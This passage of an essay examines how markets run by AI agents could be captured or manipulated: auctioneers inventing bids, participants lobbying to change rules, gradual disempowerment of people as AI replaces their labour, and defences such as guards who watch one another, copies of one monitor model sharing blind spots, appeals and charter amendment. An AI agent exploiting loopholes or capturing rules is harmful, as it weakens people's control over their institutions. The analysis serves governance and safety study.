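| First-price auction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price auction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rising-price auction | Yes | Yes | No |

In a first-price auction, an invented rival bid is useless because the winner pays its own bid. The rising-price auction discourages invented bids because the auctioneer doesn't know how high the last bidder will go. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10, and the last rival drops out at $7. The auctioneer can sell for $7 now, or pretend the rival is still bidding and continue to $9. The remaining bidder's value lies between $7 and $10, so it has only a one in three chance of staying until $9. The auctioneer would collect $3 on average by cheating, compared with $7 by being honest.

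This is a second argument for the clock format that helped older language models bid correctly. But the format takes many rounds, and Akbarpour and Li note that some online advertising auctions have to finish within milliseconds. A queue for computing time may face a similar limit.

Some auctioneers cheat. One in Connecticut admitted charging a trusting customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was considerably lower. Akbarpour and Li quote a 2017 trade newsletter reporting that some sellers of online advertising raised their minimum prices after the bids had arrived. Neither the advertisers nor the websites saw all the data, so they couldn't easily detect this. Software does much of the bidding for online advertising, so this route has a close precedent in markets that programs already use.

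Bidders' suspicion can undermine the rule even if the provider never cheats. If bidders expect the provider to charge them almost their full bid, they should bid below their values, as they would in a first-price auction. Claude Sonnet 5's low bids under the "price to win" wording were a mistake under honest rules, but they would make sense against a dishonest auctioneer.

Designers can also be biased without cheating. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, is wary of the word "design" because it suggests that experts can give communities unbiased advice about their institutions. In his view, the experts are part of the process through which institutions develop.

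### Capture without a plot

In each of these routes, someone tries to turn the rules to their advantage, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system sought power. Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically. They do so because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these systems depend on people for work, taxes and military service. For example, a government that needs educated workers has a reason to pay for schools, whatever its leaders want.

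If AI takes over most of this work, institutions will have less reason to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less responsive to them. Where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can also use the money to change laws and public opinion, which helps it grow richer still. People might eventually lack the resources to meet their basic needs.

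The same thing could happen on a smaller scale in a market of agents. Suppose 90 per cent of a platform's fees come from agents that trade with other agents on behalf of automated companies. The platform would lose little revenue if its human users left, so even if no one lobbied it, it would have little reason to listen to them about the rules.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts treat technology as driving history and people as bystanders. They include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out how people notice what is happening, argue about it and organise against it. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and people who expect AI to take away their influence may similarly act early enough to change the outcome. Jedlička thinks these reactions may cause the most serious disruption, before AI reaches the point that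 people fear.

The criticism is a good reason to doubt that the process is inevitable, but it is less persuasive as a prediction that opposition would succeed. Jedlička uses historical comparisons mainly as illustrations. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that automation weakens the main means of resisting, because a strike has little force if machines can do the strikers' jobs, and a state with automated security forces doesn't need soldiers who might refuse orders. Both sides argue from history and current trends, since no society has yet been through the change they describe.

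### What the defences cost

A designer could publish the rules and give up the power to change them. Participants then couldn't win exceptions by lobbying or threatening to leave, or influence future prices by refusing to buy. An auctioneer could still invent a bid, because doing so doesn't require changing the rules. To limit this, the auctioneer could publish every bid in encrypted form before any are opened, and then be required to open them all. A false bid would have to be submitted before the others are known, so it could only act as a minimum price. But would-be colluders could also learn a good deal about one another from the published bids once they are opened.

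Unchangeable rules also preserve mistakes. One of Hurwicz's examples of enforcement without guards is a device that slashes the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. No one can bribe it, but it would also slash the tyres of an ambulance. In a market with unchangeable rules, participants that found a loophole could use it for as long as the market existed.

Another defence is to divide power. Törnberg recommends separating functions whose purposes conflict, such as producing work and evaluating it. Baronchelli disagrees with the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes that only a single sovereign could prevent disorder. Baronchelli expects a few large platforms to become sovereigns over their own agents, with no one able to settle disputes between the platforms, and would prefer different institutions to hold different powers. Ostrom's followers call a system with several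 overlapping authorities *polycentric*. McGinnis explains that such a system needs common rules and a way to resolve conflicts, as well as many organisations.

Hurwicz suggested that guards could watch one another in a circle. One guards the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. This avoids the need for an endless chain of guards, but it fails if all three agree to share the treasure. It also depends on the guards making different mistakes. If three monitors each miss one offence in ten independently, only one in a thousand will get past all three, but if they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, one in ten still will.

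Separate institutions can also pass influence to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that taxes AI companies and distributes the money to people who have lost their jobs. This limits the companies' economic power over people, but it makes people depend on the state at a time when the state needs their taxes less.

People could also let agents adjust operational rules while keeping control of the constitutional ones. Törnberg wants people to decide what a population of agents is for and which risks are acceptable, and to answer for those decisions to everyone affected. The agents would remain free to choose their methods. Voters could then act as the final guards, as in Hurwicz's account of elections, where they remove officials who fail to control corrupt subordinates.

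Human control is slow, and people may not understand what they are approving. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the current law is. If they do, influencing the AI adviser may be enough to change the law. Lobbyists can also directly approach the people who approve the rules.

Hurwicz also had some hope for what he called "intervenors", people such as honest judges who have the power to stop corruption and whose own ethics keep them from being corrupt. He thought such people exist but are rare, and that self-interest could sometimes stop corruption without them. An AI monitor with reliably honest values would also be an intervenor. Institutions may therefore remove the need for every agent to be good but make it more important that the enforcers are.

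Appeals can correct individual errors that the other defences miss. Baronchelli's test of a system is whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm. This is difficult when no one wrote the terms that caused it. Each agent's owner authorised its bargains, but no one authorised the going price or standard conditions that emerged from thousands of them. An appeals body that could only enforce written rules could not help.

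Setting a fee for appeals is also difficult. If an appeal costs 5 dollars, none of the thousand users who each lost 1 dollar will file one. If it is free, a single firm's agents can file thousands and bury the real complaints. The users could share the cost of a joint appeal, but someone would have to organise it, which brings back Olson's problem. Törnberg adds that appeals may repeat the original bias unless the people or agents who hear them are independent.

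### Rules that people can correct

These defences conflict. Rules that are hard to change are hard to capture but also hard to correct, and participants could use any process for correcting the rules to capture them.

More frequent reviews replace outdated rules sooner but give participants more chances to capture the rules. Suppose that once a year conditions change and make a rule outdated, and that the outdated rule costs users 10 dollars a month until the next review. Suppose also that each review carries a 5 per cent chance that participants will insert a change that costs users 100 dollars. With monthly reviews, an outdated rule lasts half a month on average and costs 5 dollars a year, while the expected loss from capture is 60 dollars. With one review a year, the outdated rule costs 60 dollars on average and the expected loss from capture is 5. The total is 65 dollars a year in both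 cases, compared with 35 for three or four reviews a year.

AI agents would probably make both problems worse. If they find loopholes faster, a flawed rule does more damage each month, which is a reason to review rules more often. But each review also becomes riskier if the agents are better at lobbying, and that is a reason to hold fewer. The best frequency could therefore rise or fall, and a designer would have to estimate both effects for its own market.

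A platform could use Ostrom's levels to make some rules harder to change than others. Software could adjust a fine every week, but only within limits set by the platform's charter, and changing those limits would require a vote by human users. A participant who captured the software would then gain less. Capturing the charter would become more valuable, so the platform would have to protect it more heavily than the weekly adjustments.

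Excluding participants from rule-making altogether would go against much of what Ostrom found. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists features that lasting institutions tend to share. One is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. They know when a rule isn't working and have a reason to fix it. In a market of AI agents, the people affected include the agents' principals and bystanders. A designer can give these people a vote without giving one to each agent, although their agents may still advise them how to use it.

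A charter also has to protect the procedure for amending it. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) discusses the philosopher Peter Suber's "paradox of self-amendment", which arises when a rule authorizes its own amendment. If a charter requires a two-thirds vote to change any clause, two thirds of the voters can lower that requirement to a simple majority, and from then on a simple majority can rewrite everything else.

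Fixed limits of this kind prevent only the abuses their designers anticipated. The testing software in Rehm's fishery stopped agents from passing laws that created money or set catch limits low enough to force members into poverty, but it let a majority expel anyone. A designer can close such a gap only by keeping some power to amend the charter. Requiring a month's notice before an amendment takes effect would give a thousand scattered users time to learn about a bad one and object, but it would also leave a dangerous loophole open for a month after the notice made it public.
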